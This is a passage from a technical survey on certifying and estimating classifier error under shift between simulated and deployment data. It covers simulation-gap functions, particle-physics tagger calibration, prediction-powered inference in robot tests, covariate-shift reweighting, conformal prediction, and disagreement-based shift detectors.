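For the simulated Higgs events that Bechtle and colleagues attacked, which have 30 features, halving the distance would take 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as many samples. Comparing a simulated sample directly with a recorded one therefore tends to give a large distance even if the simulation is perfect. The Hellinger distance is even worse, because any finite sample is at the maximum distance of 1 from any continuous distribution. Using it requires estimating the densities first, which Weber and colleagues call largely an open problem for realistic data. *ODD* (2025), which estimates performance under shift by other means, likewise notes that such bounds usually can't give a figure for deployment because divergences are hard to estimate.

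Missing labels are a further difficulty because the certificates require the distance between joint distributions of inputs and labels. Under covariate shift, the distance between the input distributions is enough. But an offset of 0.5 in the one-feature example is not covariate shift, and the total variation distance is 0.12 for the inputs alone and 0.20 with labels. In general, the input distance is only a lower bound on the joint distance, and labels can change without any change in the input distribution. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) calls worst-case bounds of this kind intractable without strong assumptions about what one can observe.

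If developers had labelled deployment data, they could measure the distance between the joint distributions of scores and labels, which have far fewer dimensions than the inputs, and the certificates would still hold. But they could also use those labels to count errors directly, which takes fewer samples and needs no radius. Developers could instead set the radius to the distance between two event generators, but that choice is no better founded than any other two-point variation.

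*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) uses a test instead of assuming that deployment stays within a given radius of the training distribution. Its algorithm checks whether the moments (averages of powers and products of the features) of an unlabelled deployment sample are close to those of the training distribution. If they are, one can prove a limit on how often deployment inputs fall where the learned approximation is poor. This avoids estimating a full distance between the distributions, but it does not check whether the relation between input and label is the same in deployment.

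### Simulation-gap functions

Control engineers have tried to measure a gap instead of assuming one. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, compare a simple mathematical model of a machine with a detailed simulator. Let f(x, u) be the model's prediction of the next state when the machine is in state x and receives command u, and let f̂(x, u) be the simulator's. A *simulation-gap function* γ satisfies

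|f̂ᵢ(x, u) − fᵢ(x, u)| ≤ γᵢ(x, u)

for every component i of the state, every state in a bounded region and every command in a finite list. They construct it in these steps:

1. Cover the region with a grid in which every state is within a distance h of some grid point.
2. Run the model and the simulator for one time step from each grid point with each command.
3. Fit the lowest polynomial that lies above all the measured differences.
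4. Add a margin of h times the fastest rate at which the difference and the polynomial can change with the state.

The controller then treats the gap as a disturbance of known maximum size. In a pendulum test, a controller designed to allow for the gap stayed within its permitted region in the simulator, while one designed without it did not. The largest gap in angular velocity fell from 0.20 to 0.056 as h fell from 0.011 to 0.0022. The exact figures are doubtful because, on the finest grid, the published formula gives at least 0.0076 for the pendulum's angle, but the published table gives 0.0048. The paper claims certainty for its bound, but it estimates the rates of change in step 4 from a finite number of runs, and an underestimate would invalidate the bound.

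That version also assumes that the simulator always gives the same result from the same starting point. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) shows that this assumption can be dangerous. A controller of the earlier kind was run 1,000 times on a simulated wheeled robot with random sensor and motor errors, and 44 runs ended in collisions. The paper's new function bounds the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average result, with a stated confidence. The proof controls the sampling error at each state and command separately, so it doesn't clearly justify that confidence for the whole grid of states and commands.

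Both papers measure the gap between two models, assuming that the detailed simulator is close to reality. They also concern controllers whose states have few enough dimensions to cover with a grid. The pendulum's state has only two, and collecting the data and fitting the function still took almost two hours. Physicists could do something similar for a classifier by passing the same simulated collisions through a fast and a detailed detector simulation and measuring the distance between the two versions of each input. The average distance would give a valid Wasserstein radius between the two simulations, but not between either of them and the real detector.

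## What do labelled deployment data add?

If developers can label a random sample of deployment inputs, they can run the classifier on the sample and count its errors. The result is valid whatever caused the gap between simulation and deployment, so they need neither a radius nor a list of uncertain simulator settings. But this takes many labels, and in some fields nobody can label an input by looking at it.

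### Counting errors in a random sample

If a classifier errs on a share p of deployment inputs and developers label n of them at random, the observed share of errors has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p)/n ).

In the one-feature example with an offset of 0.5, p is 18.8%. With 100 labelled cases, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is about 15 points wide; with 10,000 cases, these fall to 0.39 and about 1.5 points. If the noise had grown to 1.5 instead, the same procedure would give an estimate near 25.2%, even if the developers did not know that the noise had changed.

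The interval is valid only if the sample is random, so cases can't be chosen because they are easy to label. If labellers mislabel 2% of the cases, the measured error rate can be off by up to 2 percentage points, however many cases they label. The interval also describes deployment only at the time of sampling, so it goes out of date if the instrument or its inputs later change.

When errors are rare, direct sampling requires many labelled cases. As with randomly drawn simulator settings, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no errors, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Estimating a small error rate takes even more labels than setting an upper limit on it, because the estimate's relative precision depends on the number of errors found. If the true rate is 0.1%, an estimate with a standard error of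 a tenth of that rate requires about 100 errors, and therefore about 100,000 labels.

Rare classes cause a similar problem, since only positives can be used to estimate efficiency. If one input in 1,000 is positive, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten positives, and an efficiency near 80% then has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Labelling only the inputs that the classifier accepts takes much less work, but it provides no information about the positives that the classifier missed. Developers can instead sample high-scoring inputs more heavily and weight the results to compensate. This works well if most missed positives score just below the threshold. If some have very low scores, each one found may represent thousands of others, and the estimate becomes unreliable.

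### Measuring a scale factor with top-quark events

Nobody can tell from a recorded jet whether it came from a bottom quark, so physicists select events in which they know from other evidence which particles to expect. In *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events*, the ATLAS Collaboration (2026) used this approach to measure the efficiency of its GN2 tagger on collisions from 2022 and 2023.

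A top quark nearly always decays into a W boson and a bottom quark, so an event with a top quark and its antiparticle should contain two b-jets. ATLAS required exactly two jets, plus exactly one electron and one muon with opposite charges, which suggests that both W bosons decayed into leptons. The selection doesn't use the GN2 score, so it doesn't favour the jets that GN2 recognises.

Some of the selected jets still come from other sources. To reduce their number, ATLAS paired each jet with one of the leptons. A jet and a lepton from the same top quark have a combined mass of at most about 150 GeV, so the signal region contains the events in which both pairs are below 175 GeV. In the simulation, both jets are b-jets in only about 58% of signal-region events. Events in which at least one pair has a larger mass form three control regions, which contain more jets from other sources.

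A fit then estimates the efficiency and the mixture of jets together:

1. Sort the events by the momenta of their two jets. Four momentum ranges give ten combinations in each region.
2. In the signal region, also sort each jet into one of six intervals of the GN2 score. This makes 360 bins, and the control regions add 30.
3. Predict the number of events in each bin. For given momenta, the prediction for score intervals j and k is

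   n_bb P_b(j) P_b(k) + n_bl P_b(j) P_l(k) + n_lb P_l(j) P_b(k) + n_ll P_l(j) P_l(k).

Here P_b(j) is the probability that a b-jet scores in interval j, P_l(j) is the same probability for any other jet, and n_bl is the number of events in which only the higher-momentum jet is a b-jet. The other numbers are defined the same way.
4. Find the values that make the observed counts most probable. The fit has 20 free efficiencies and 40 free factors that correct the simulated mixture of jets.

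The control regions help determine the mixture. The fit multiplied the simulated number of events with two b-jets by 0.78 to 0.93, depending on the momenta. Without this correction, a shortage of b-jets in the sample could look like a loss of efficiency. ATLAS took P_l from simulation rather than from the fit and corrected it with a separate measurement, which raised the rates by 30–50% in most score intervals.

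ATLAS estimated the systematic uncertainties by repeating the fit with altered simulations and recording how much the efficiency changed. The table gives the main contributions for jets with momenta between 60 and 140 GeV. The high-score interval contains the 65% of simulated b-jets with the highest scores, and the low-score interval contains the 10% with the lowest.

| Source of uncertainty | High scores | Low scores |
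|---|---|---|
| Detector response | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| Modelling of top-quark pairs | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Modelling of single top quarks | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| Other jets that resemble b-jets | below 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Number of simulated events | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Number of recorded events | 0.4% | 3.0% |
| Total | 0.9% | 7.8% |

The total ranges from about 1% to 25% over all momenta and is largest for low-scoring jets with momenta below 40 GeV. The scale factors range from 0.9 to 1.3, and ATLAS analyses apply them as weights to simulated events.

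In the high-score interval, four times as many recorded events would reduce the total uncertainty only from 0.9% to about 0.8%, because most of it comes from the simulation. The largest contribution in both columns comes mainly from a two-point variation, in which ATLAS compares two ways of handling the overlap between events with two top quarks and events with a single top quark and a W boson. These two kinds of event can produce the same particles. So the measurement still depends on simulation, mainly to predict which jets the sample contains, but no longer to predict GN2's scores for b-jets.

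The scale factors describe b-jets from top quarks. Physicists who apply them to b-jets from another process assume that, for jets with the same momentum and score, the ratio of real to simulated efficiency is the same in both processes.

### Proxy samples

This assumption becomes much more important when physicists can't isolate the target class at all. CMS has taggers that look for a heavy, fast-moving particle, such as a Higgs boson, whose decay into two bottom or two charm quarks ends up in one wide jet. It is hard to obtain a pure sample of such jets from recorded collisions. CMS therefore measures the scale factor on *proxy jets*, which resemble the signal and are easier to select, as it explains in *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in Lorentz-boosted topologies in proton-proton collisions* (2025). If ε stands for efficiency, this assumes that

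ε_data(signal) / ε_sim(signal) = ε_data(proxy) / ε_sim(proxy).

CMS used three kinds of proxy to calibrate taggers for bottom quarks:

- **Gluon jets chosen by a decision tree.** A gluon can split into two bottom quarks, but the resulting jet more often contains extra radiation than a Higgs jet does. CMS trained a boosted decision tree, a classifier that combines many simple rules, to select gluon jets with little of it.
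- **Gluon jets that contain a muon.** Bottom quarks often produce muons, so requiring one removes most other jets. CMS also required the jet's energy to lie mainly in two clumps. This method works only for taggers that make no explicit use of the muon.
- **Z bosons that decay into two bottom quarks.** These jets are the most similar to Higgs jets, but they are scarce. CMS had to measure them as a small peak in the mass distribution on top of a large background.

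To allow for imperfect proxies, CMS varied how closely the proxies resembled the signal and measured the effect on the scale factor. For the decision tree, it applied nine selections separately to jets that passed and jets that failed the tagger, then averaged over the 81 combinations. With ParticleNet-MD, a graph neural network, set to accept 40% of signal jets, the choice of selection added an average uncertainty of 0.05 to the scale factor. The corresponding uncertainty for the muon method was 0.28. The Z method needed no such selection, but its statistical uncertainty was 0.35.

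The three methods agreed within their uncertainties, although the decision tree generally gave larger scale factors than the muon method. CMS attributes this partly to the different kinds of jet that the two methods select. If so, the ratio of real to simulated efficiency differs between the two proxies, and at least one of them must have a different ratio from the signal. CMS combined the results in a weighted average, which it expects to reduce the bias of each method. But averaging cannot remove an error that both gluon methods share, and the Z method is too imprecise to reveal such an error unless it is large.

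CMS used simulated jets to check how closely the proxies resemble the signal. This check shows that the tagger responds similarly to both in simulation, but not that the simulation has the same errors for both. Better taggers also make proxies harder to find, because the newer networks distinguish Higgs jets from gluon jets more accurately.

CMS could not use the Z method to calibrate DeepAK8-MD because the tagger's scores still depended too much on jet mass after invariance training. DeepAK8-MD's scale factors were generally below one, whereas simulation and data agreed better for ParticleNet-MD.

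### Combining real and simulated cases

In other fields, developers can sometimes build a simulated copy of each labelled real case. A robotics laboratory, for example, can simulate an object in the same position as the real one. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a few of these pairs of real and simulated cases to correct an estimate made from many simulated cases.

Let Y be 1 if the classifier errs on a real case and 0 if it doesn't, and let F be the same for the simulated twin. With n pairs and N further simulated cases, the estimated error rate is

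(1/N) Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ).

The first term is the error rate in simulation. The second, called the *rectifier*, is the average difference between real and simulated outcomes in the pairs. If the simulation understates the error rate by 10 points, the rectifier adds 10 points on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however poor the simulator is, provided that the real cases are a random sample of deployment and the further simulated cases represent the same population. Its variance is

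Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n.

Suppose the true error rate is 18.8% and developers have 100 labelled real cases. Counting the errors in those cases gives an estimate with a standard error of 3.9 points. If they add 10,000 simulated cases, and the paired outcomes disagree 5% of the time, equally often in each direction, then Var(Y − F) is 0.05 and the standard error falls to about 2.3 points. Reaching that precision with real cases alone would take about 300 of them. Simulating more cases would barely help, since the rectifier alone contributes 2.2 points.

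The simulator helps only if Var(Y − F) is smaller than Var(Y). When real and simulated outcomes have equal variances, their correlation must be above 0.5. In the example, the advantage disappears once the outcomes disagree in about 15% of pairs. Even a simulator that matches the average error rate exactly doesn't help here if it can't predict which cases the classifier gets wrong.

Developers can limit the damage from a weak simulator by multiplying every F in the formula by a weight. With many simulated cases and the best weight, the variance is (1 − ρ²) Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between Y and F. This is never larger than Var(Y)/n, the variance without the simulator. But developers have to estimate the weight from the same few pairs, which can make the confidence interval too narrow.

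Simulated cases are also a poor substitute for labels when errors are rare. If 100 pairs all agree, we can be 95% confident only that no more than 3% of cases disagree. The real error rate could then be up to 3 percentage points above the simulated one, so the test can't show that it is below a limit of 0.1%.

### Results from robot tests

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to robot policies that pick up objects and put them down elsewhere. Its version, SureSim, also includes the paired cases in the simulation average. SureSim's confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials, as long as scores stay within a known range.

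The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a virtual model of each from a single photograph. They took more than 2,100 other virtual objects from a public collection. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success. They averaged the simulated scores over slightly different starting positions because a single attempt depends heavily on chance. The table shows how many real trials the method saved with 60 pairs at 90% confidence.

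| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀, a general-purpose policy, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulations reduced the average interval width from 0.187 to 0.160. The two π₀ tests used the same robot and simulator and differed only in whether they included a fourth starting position, which was harder both in reality and in simulation. Most of the correlation of 0.59 therefore seems to come from the simulator correctly predicting that this position was hard. Among the three easier positions, the simulator could not predict which attempts would go worse.

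The formal guarantee requires the extra simulated objects to come from the same population as the real ones. Here they came from a different collection, although the researchers removed objects without a real counterpart. If the remaining objects were easier to grasp, the estimate would be too high. The pairs contain only the original objects, so they could not correct this error. Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching virtual models exists yet.

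*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of estimate in a testing protocol called MetaFine. The protocol specifies the test conditions and randomly selects which of them a laboratory must repeat on a real robot, so that laboratories can compare results. Users scan their workspace to build the simulated scene. In a trial, a robot had to grasp an E-shaped object. The trial used 1,000 simulations and three sets of 20 pairs for each of two policies, with 300 real attempts as a reference.

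| Policy | Success in 300 real attempts | Estimates from 20 real attempts | Estimates with simulation added |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 65.0% | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% |
| π₀ | 60.3% | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% |

Adding simulation reduced the standard deviation of the three estimates from 11.5 to 2.6 points for π₀.₅ and from 5.8 to 2.9 points for π₀. Xu and colleagues present this as a substantial gain in stability, but three estimates are too few to measure a spread, and the paired outcomes suggest that the gain was due to chance.

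For π₀.₅, the real and simulated outcomes disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, so Var(Y − F) is about 0.31, while the variance of the real outcomes alone is 0.22. By the variance formula, adding simulation should have raised the standard error of each estimate from 10.4 to 12.5 points. For π₀, the outcomes disagreed in 15 of 60 pairs, and the standard error should have risen from 10.9 to 11.3 points. If these figures are right, a spread as small as the one observed would occur only about one time in 20 for each policy. Even the best weight on the simulated outcomes would have reduced the standard error by only about 5% for π₀.₅ and 12% for π₀.

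### Simulation credibility in vehicle law

Regulators of automated driving face the same question, because manufacturers use simulation to support their safety claims. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles. Part 4 of its third annex contains documentation requirements and principles for assessing the credibility of a "virtual toolchain", the simulation software used to validate the driving system. According to a recital, authorities need criteria for judging validation results, particularly those from such toolchains. The European Commission (2026) amended the annex on 3 March 2026, including its rules on how manufacturers extend safety management to their suppliers.

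Similar principles appear in a UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, which help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. *ADS* (2024), a draft from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), proposed credibility provisions for planned UN rules on automated driving.

The SureSim results suggest that such an assessment should cover the particular system and driving conditions as well as the software. For π₀, the same simulator was informative for one set of starting positions and useless for another. Similarly, a simulator that predicts a vehicle's behaviour well on motorways may predict it poorly in car parks.

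The EU regulation also requires manufacturers to report specified occurrences once the vehicles are in service. These reports can reveal failures that the simulator missed, but they are not a random sample of journeys, so they don't give an error rate by themselves.

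## What can unlabelled deployment data show?

Labels are expensive, but a deployed classifier collects unlabelled inputs at almost no cost. Developers can check whether these inputs differ from the simulated ones. To estimate the error rate as well, they must make an assumption about how inputs relate to labels. Most methods assume covariate shift, which means that the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input stays the same. When that assumption fails, the estimated error can fall while the real error rises.

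### Reweighting simulated errors

Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of inputs in the nominal simulation and in deployment. Under covariate shift, the classifier has the same chance of error at a given x in both, and only the frequency of x differs. Therefore

err_Q = E_P[ w(x) · 1{f(x) ≠ y} ], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where 1{…} equals 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. *Importance weighting* applies this formula to a labelled simulated sample. An input that is twice as common in deployment as in simulation counts twice.

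In the one-feature example, suppose the deployment inputs cluster around the threshold and follow N(0, 1), while the relation between input and label stays the same. The weight is then 1.65/cosh(x), which is largest at the threshold. The weighted average of the simulated errors is 22.2%, which is the true error rate in deployment.

Developers rarely know w(x), but they can estimate it with a second classifier that distinguishes simulated inputs from deployment inputs. If this classifier gives an input a probability c of coming from deployment, the weight is proportional to c/(1 − c). The weights become harder to estimate as the number of features grows.

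Unequal weights make the estimate noisier, because a few inputs then dominate the average. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted inputs that would be about as informative:

n_eff = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

If deployment inputs follow N(0, 1), 10,000 simulated inputs are as informative as about 8,200 inputs drawn from deployment. If deployment inputs follow N(3, 1), the same 10,000 are as informative as about 90, and for N(4, 1) a few extreme simulated inputs determine the result.

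A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee that every part of the deployment data is well represented in the labelled data. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the labelled data and about 1% of the deployment data. Members of the subgroup have a weight of 21 and everyone else has a weight of 0.99, so the effective sample size is 83% of the actual sample size. But 10,000 labelled inputs include only about five members of the subgroup, too few to measure its error rate.

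If some deployment inputs are unlike anything the simulator produces, p(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. Suppose a fault makes 1% of inputs read 1,000. No simulated input is close to that value, so reweighting can't show how the classifier performs on these inputs. Developers can still count them and assume the classifier gets them all wrong. If nothing else has changed, this gives an upper limit of 16.7% on the error rate, which is actually 16.2%.

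### The same average with different error rates

An offset of 0.5 raises the average input in the one-feature example from 0 to 0.5, and so does a change in class shares from 50:50 to 75:25 in favour of positives. The table compares these changes with two others. The importance-weighted estimates assume that the developers know the density ratio exactly and have unlimited simulated data.

| Change in deployment | Average input | Variance of inputs | Importance-weighted estimate | Actual error |
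|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Every input rises by 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Positives rise from 50% to 75% | 0.5 | 1.75 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Noise grows from 1 to 1.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 13.7% | 25.2% |
| Covariate shift to N(0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Developers who monitor only the average can't distinguish the offset, which raises the error rate, from the change in class shares, which doesn't change it. The full distribution of inputs differs between the two cases. The offset moves the distribution without changing its shape, whereas the change in class shares reduces the variance to 1.75 and makes the distribution lopsided. With 10,000 inputs, the estimated variance has a standard error of about 0.024, so the difference is easy to detect. If the developers know that only these two changes are possible, and that the simulation has the right distribution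 within each class, they can work out which one happened and calculate the error rate.

That knowledge must come from something other than the inputs, because a covariate shift could produce exactly the same distribution of inputs as the offset, with an error rate of 15.5%. Importance weighting assumes a covariate shift, so it estimates 15.5% under the offset, when the real error rate is 18.8%. The estimate is even less accurate when the noise grows. The wider spread puts more inputs far from the threshold, where the classifier rarely erred in simulation, so the estimate falls to 13.7% while the real error rate rises to 25.2%.

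The estimate for the change in class shares is right only because the two classes are symmetric. Importance weighting puts the fraction of positive verdicts that are correct at 85.7%, but the true figure is 94.1%.

### Prediction sets under covariate shift

Developers can also let the classifier return a set of labels when it is unsure. In *conformal prediction*, they choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly, such as one minus the classifier's probability for that label. They calculate this score for the true labels of n labelled inputs not used in training (the calibration sample), then set a cutoff so that roughly a share 1 − α of the scores are at or below it. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose score is at or below the cutoff. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the calibration sample, the set contains the true label with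 probability at least 1 − α, even if the classifier is poor.

Covariate shift breaks this guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example with two kinds of input, one of which has much lower scores. If the low-scoring kind is more common in the calibration sample than in deployment, the cutoff is too low and the sets miss the true label too often.

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. For a new input x, calibration score i receives the weight

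w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

and the remaining weight, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to an imaginary score of infinity. The cutoff is the point at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. They prove that

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

if the shift is a covariate shift, the density ratio is correct up to a constant factor, and the simulation can produce every kind of input found in deployment. *KMM-CP* (2026), a newer method for the same problem, also starts from this last condition. If a new input is so unlike the calibration sample that its own weight exceeds α, the cutoff becomes infinite and the set contains every label. The guarantee then holds, but the prediction is useless.

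The probability in this guarantee is an average over new inputs and possible calibration samples. The probability for a particular class or kind of input can be lower than 1 − α, and sets with a single label can be wrong more often than α. In the one-feature example with α = 10% and no shift, the 13.6% of inputs within 0.28 of the threshold receive both labels, and the single labels given to the rest are wrong 11.6% of the time.

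Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on a regression task with 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They resampled the test data to create a known covariate shift and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the true values on average. The weighted version covered 90.8% with the true density ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one. This was a favourable test because the data had only five features and the shift was a covariate shift by construction. In the one-feature example, an offset of 0.5 lowers coverage from 90% to 87.3% without weighting and to 86.9% with it.

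A developer has only one calibration sample, and Pournaderi studies the coverage it gives. Even without shift, about half of large calibration samples give less than the promised coverage. To be confident about a particular sample, developers have to raise the cutoff. Suppose they want 95% confidence that the sets miss at most 5% of true labels, and the density ratio can be as high as 4. Pournaderi's simplest bound requires at least 9,600 calibration inputs before the sets exclude any labels, and a sharper one requires 1,100.

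The sharpest bound depends mainly on the average density ratio among the 5% of deployment inputs with the largest ratios, not on the maximum ratio. In the subgroup example, this average is 5.2 and the maximum is 21, so the sample counts for about four times as many examples as it would in a bound based on the maximum. All these results assume covariate shift.

### Estimating performance from the classifier's own scores

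Many classifiers give each input a probability of being positive. These probabilities are *calibrated* if they match actual frequencies, so that, for example, 70% of the inputs given a probability of 0.7 are positive. If the probabilities are calibrated, we can estimate the error rate without labels by averaging the chance that each verdict is wrong. But probabilities calibrated on one distribution are often badly calibrated on another.

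Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, recalibrate the probabilities for the deployment data. Their method, PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation), works as follows:

1. Estimate the density ratio with a classifier that distinguishes labelled reference inputs from deployment inputs.
2. Fit a function that converts the monitored classifier's scores into probabilities. Use the labelled reference data, weighted by the density ratio.
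3. Apply this function to the deployment scores and average the resulting chances of error.

Apart from sampling error, the accuracy estimate is off by at most the average calibration error in deployment. The method therefore relies on good calibration in deployment, which can't be measured without deployment labels.

Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with five prediction tasks in each of 50 states. They trained five types of classifier on data from 2015, used 2016 as the reference year, and estimated performance on batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. After removing unsuitable cases, they had 959 combinations of dataset and classifier, with 36,557 batches. The table gives the average error of each estimate, in units of the standard error that a batch of 2,000 would have without shift. F1 combines efficiency with the fraction of positive verdicts that are correct.

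| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume performance has not changed | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| Calibrated scores without weighting | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

If performance were stable, assuming no change would still give an error of about 0.8, because batches vary randomly. All three estimators therefore remove most of the avoidable error. PAPE is slightly better than importance weighting for accuracy and better by a larger margin for F1, probably because it replaces labels of 0 or 1 with probabilities, which are less noisy.

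Census data from consecutive years suit PAPE because they have few features and overlap heavily. Białek and colleagues state that PAPE fails if the relation between input and label changes and cannot handle inputs outside the range of the reference data. In the one-feature example with the offset, PAPE would converge to 15.5%, the same wrong answer as importance weighting.

### Tests for harmful shifts

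Developers who don't trust such an estimate may settle for an alarm. The simplest alarms compare the distribution of recent inputs with that of the training inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out that these tests don't account for the classifier's performance and can be too sensitive. In the one-feature example with 10,000 inputs, an offset of 0.05 shifts the average by 3.5 standard errors, enough to trigger most alarms, but raises the error rate by only 0.03 percentage points.

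*Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives examples of both kinds of mismatch. Blacking out the corners of handwritten digits obviously changes the images, but a simple network still classified nearly all of them correctly. In heart-disease records from different hospitals, each of nine variables had a similar distribution in the old and new data, but a network's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than guessing.

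Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, therefore designed a test, the Detectron, that depends on the classifier. It asks whether other classifiers could fit the training data equally well and still give different answers on the deployment inputs:

1. Train new classifiers to match the labels on the training data but to disagree with the deployed classifier on a small set of deployment inputs. The reward for disagreement is so small that disagreeing on every deployment input is worth less than getting one more training example right.
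2. Do the same with a set of fresh inputs from the training distribution in place of the deployment inputs. Repeat this many times to find out how much disagreement is normal.
3. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on deployment inputs exceeds the level that only 5% of the normal runs exceed.

With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the CIFAR-10 photographs, the Detectron detected the shift in 83% of runs.

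An alarm means that the training data do not determine how to label the new inputs. It doesn't show that the deployed classifier labels them wrongly, and the amount of disagreement is not an error rate. The result also depends on which classifiers are allowed to disagree. In Ginsberg's example, a curved boundary separates the points. Straight-line classifiers could not disagree even on points far from the training data, while very flexible ones could disagree on points close to it. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence, because the correct labels can change without any change in the inputs.

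The Detectron needs the training data during deployment, but privacy rules may forbid this for medical records. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, which does not need the training data during deployment. D3M draws many random variants of the network's outputs and records the largest share of inputs on which any one variant disagrees with the network's usual answer. It raises an alarm if this share is much higher than is usual on held-out training data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones, but only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels. They report few false alarms and competitive detection rates on images and hospital records.

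### Bounds from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to limit the error rate itself. For any other classifier h, which they call a critic, let Δ(f, h) be the share of deployment inputs on which f and h disagree minus the share of simulated inputs on which they disagree. If h always gave the true label, Δ(f, h) would be exactly the rise in f's error rate. Nobody has such a critic, so Rosenfeld and Garg train one to make Δ as large as possible. They then assume that the true rise is no larger than the one this critic produces. With n simulated and m deployment inputs, it follows with confidence 1 − δ that

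err_Q ≤ measured error in simulation + measured Δ(f, h) + √( (n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm) ).

With 10,000 inputs of each kind and 99% confidence, the last term is 3.4 percentage points.

The assumption is plausible if the true labels follow a simple rule, because a critic chosen to do the most damage should then do more damage than the true labels. But Rosenfeld and Garg note that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error. Checking it therefore requires the deployment labels that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

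The critics in their experiments were linear. In the one-feature example, a linear critic is a threshold with either side labelled positive. For the offset of 0.5, the worst critic gives a limit of 28.0%, above the true error of 18.8%. When the noise grows to 1.5, the limit is 21.6%, below the true error of 25.2%. The bound fails because the added noise produces more extra errors than any threshold produces extra disagreement.

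Across 11 image datasets, the bound held for every shift when the critic used all of the network's internal features, but it was off by 28 percentage points on average. A tighter version, in which the critic used only the network's final outputs, was off by 15 points and held for 98.9% of shifts. The best earlier estimator was off by about 7 points but understated the error for 70% of shifts. These figures exclude networks trained to make simulated and deployment inputs look alike internally. Such training limits how far a critic can disagree, and the tighter version held for only 75% of shifts on those networks.

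Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, found a further weakness. Training cannot maximise disagreement directly because it has no useful gradient, so both Rosenfeld and Garg and the Detectron use a smooth substitute. Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two classes, even perfect training on these substitutes can miss the critic with the largest Δ. The resulting bound may then be too low. Their replacement penalises the critic by

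−log(1 − probability it gives to f's label),

and does not favour any particular alternative label. It found the largest Δ in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and network. It also improved the Detectron on heart-disease data with five classes. With ten deployment samples, the AUC for detecting the shift rose from 0.82 to 0.91.

Even with the better critic, the bound was not fully reliable. At high confidence levels, both versions failed more often than they should have. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, possibly because they left out the networks trained to make the two kinds of input look alike, which Marchant and colleagues seem to have included.

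### Learners that can refuse

Another approach gives a guarantee only when the deployment inputs pass a test. Klivans and co-authors introduced a framework for this called *testable learning with distribution shift*. The learner receives labelled training data and unlabelled deployment inputs, and must either return a classifier with a certified low error in deployment or reject the deployment data. It must also accept with high probability when the deployment inputs follow the training distribution, which rules out a learner that always rejects. The moment-matching algorithm in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* belongs to this line of work.

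The certificate also depends on whether some classifier in a known family fits both the training and the deployment labels well. If none does, the certified error grows. Unlabelled inputs cannot show whether such a classifier exists.

In the one-feature example, a test that compares averages and variances would reject the offset and the wider noise, which both do harm. It would also reject the harmless change in class shares. So after a rejection, developers know that the guarantee no longer applies, but they don't know whether the classifier has become worse.

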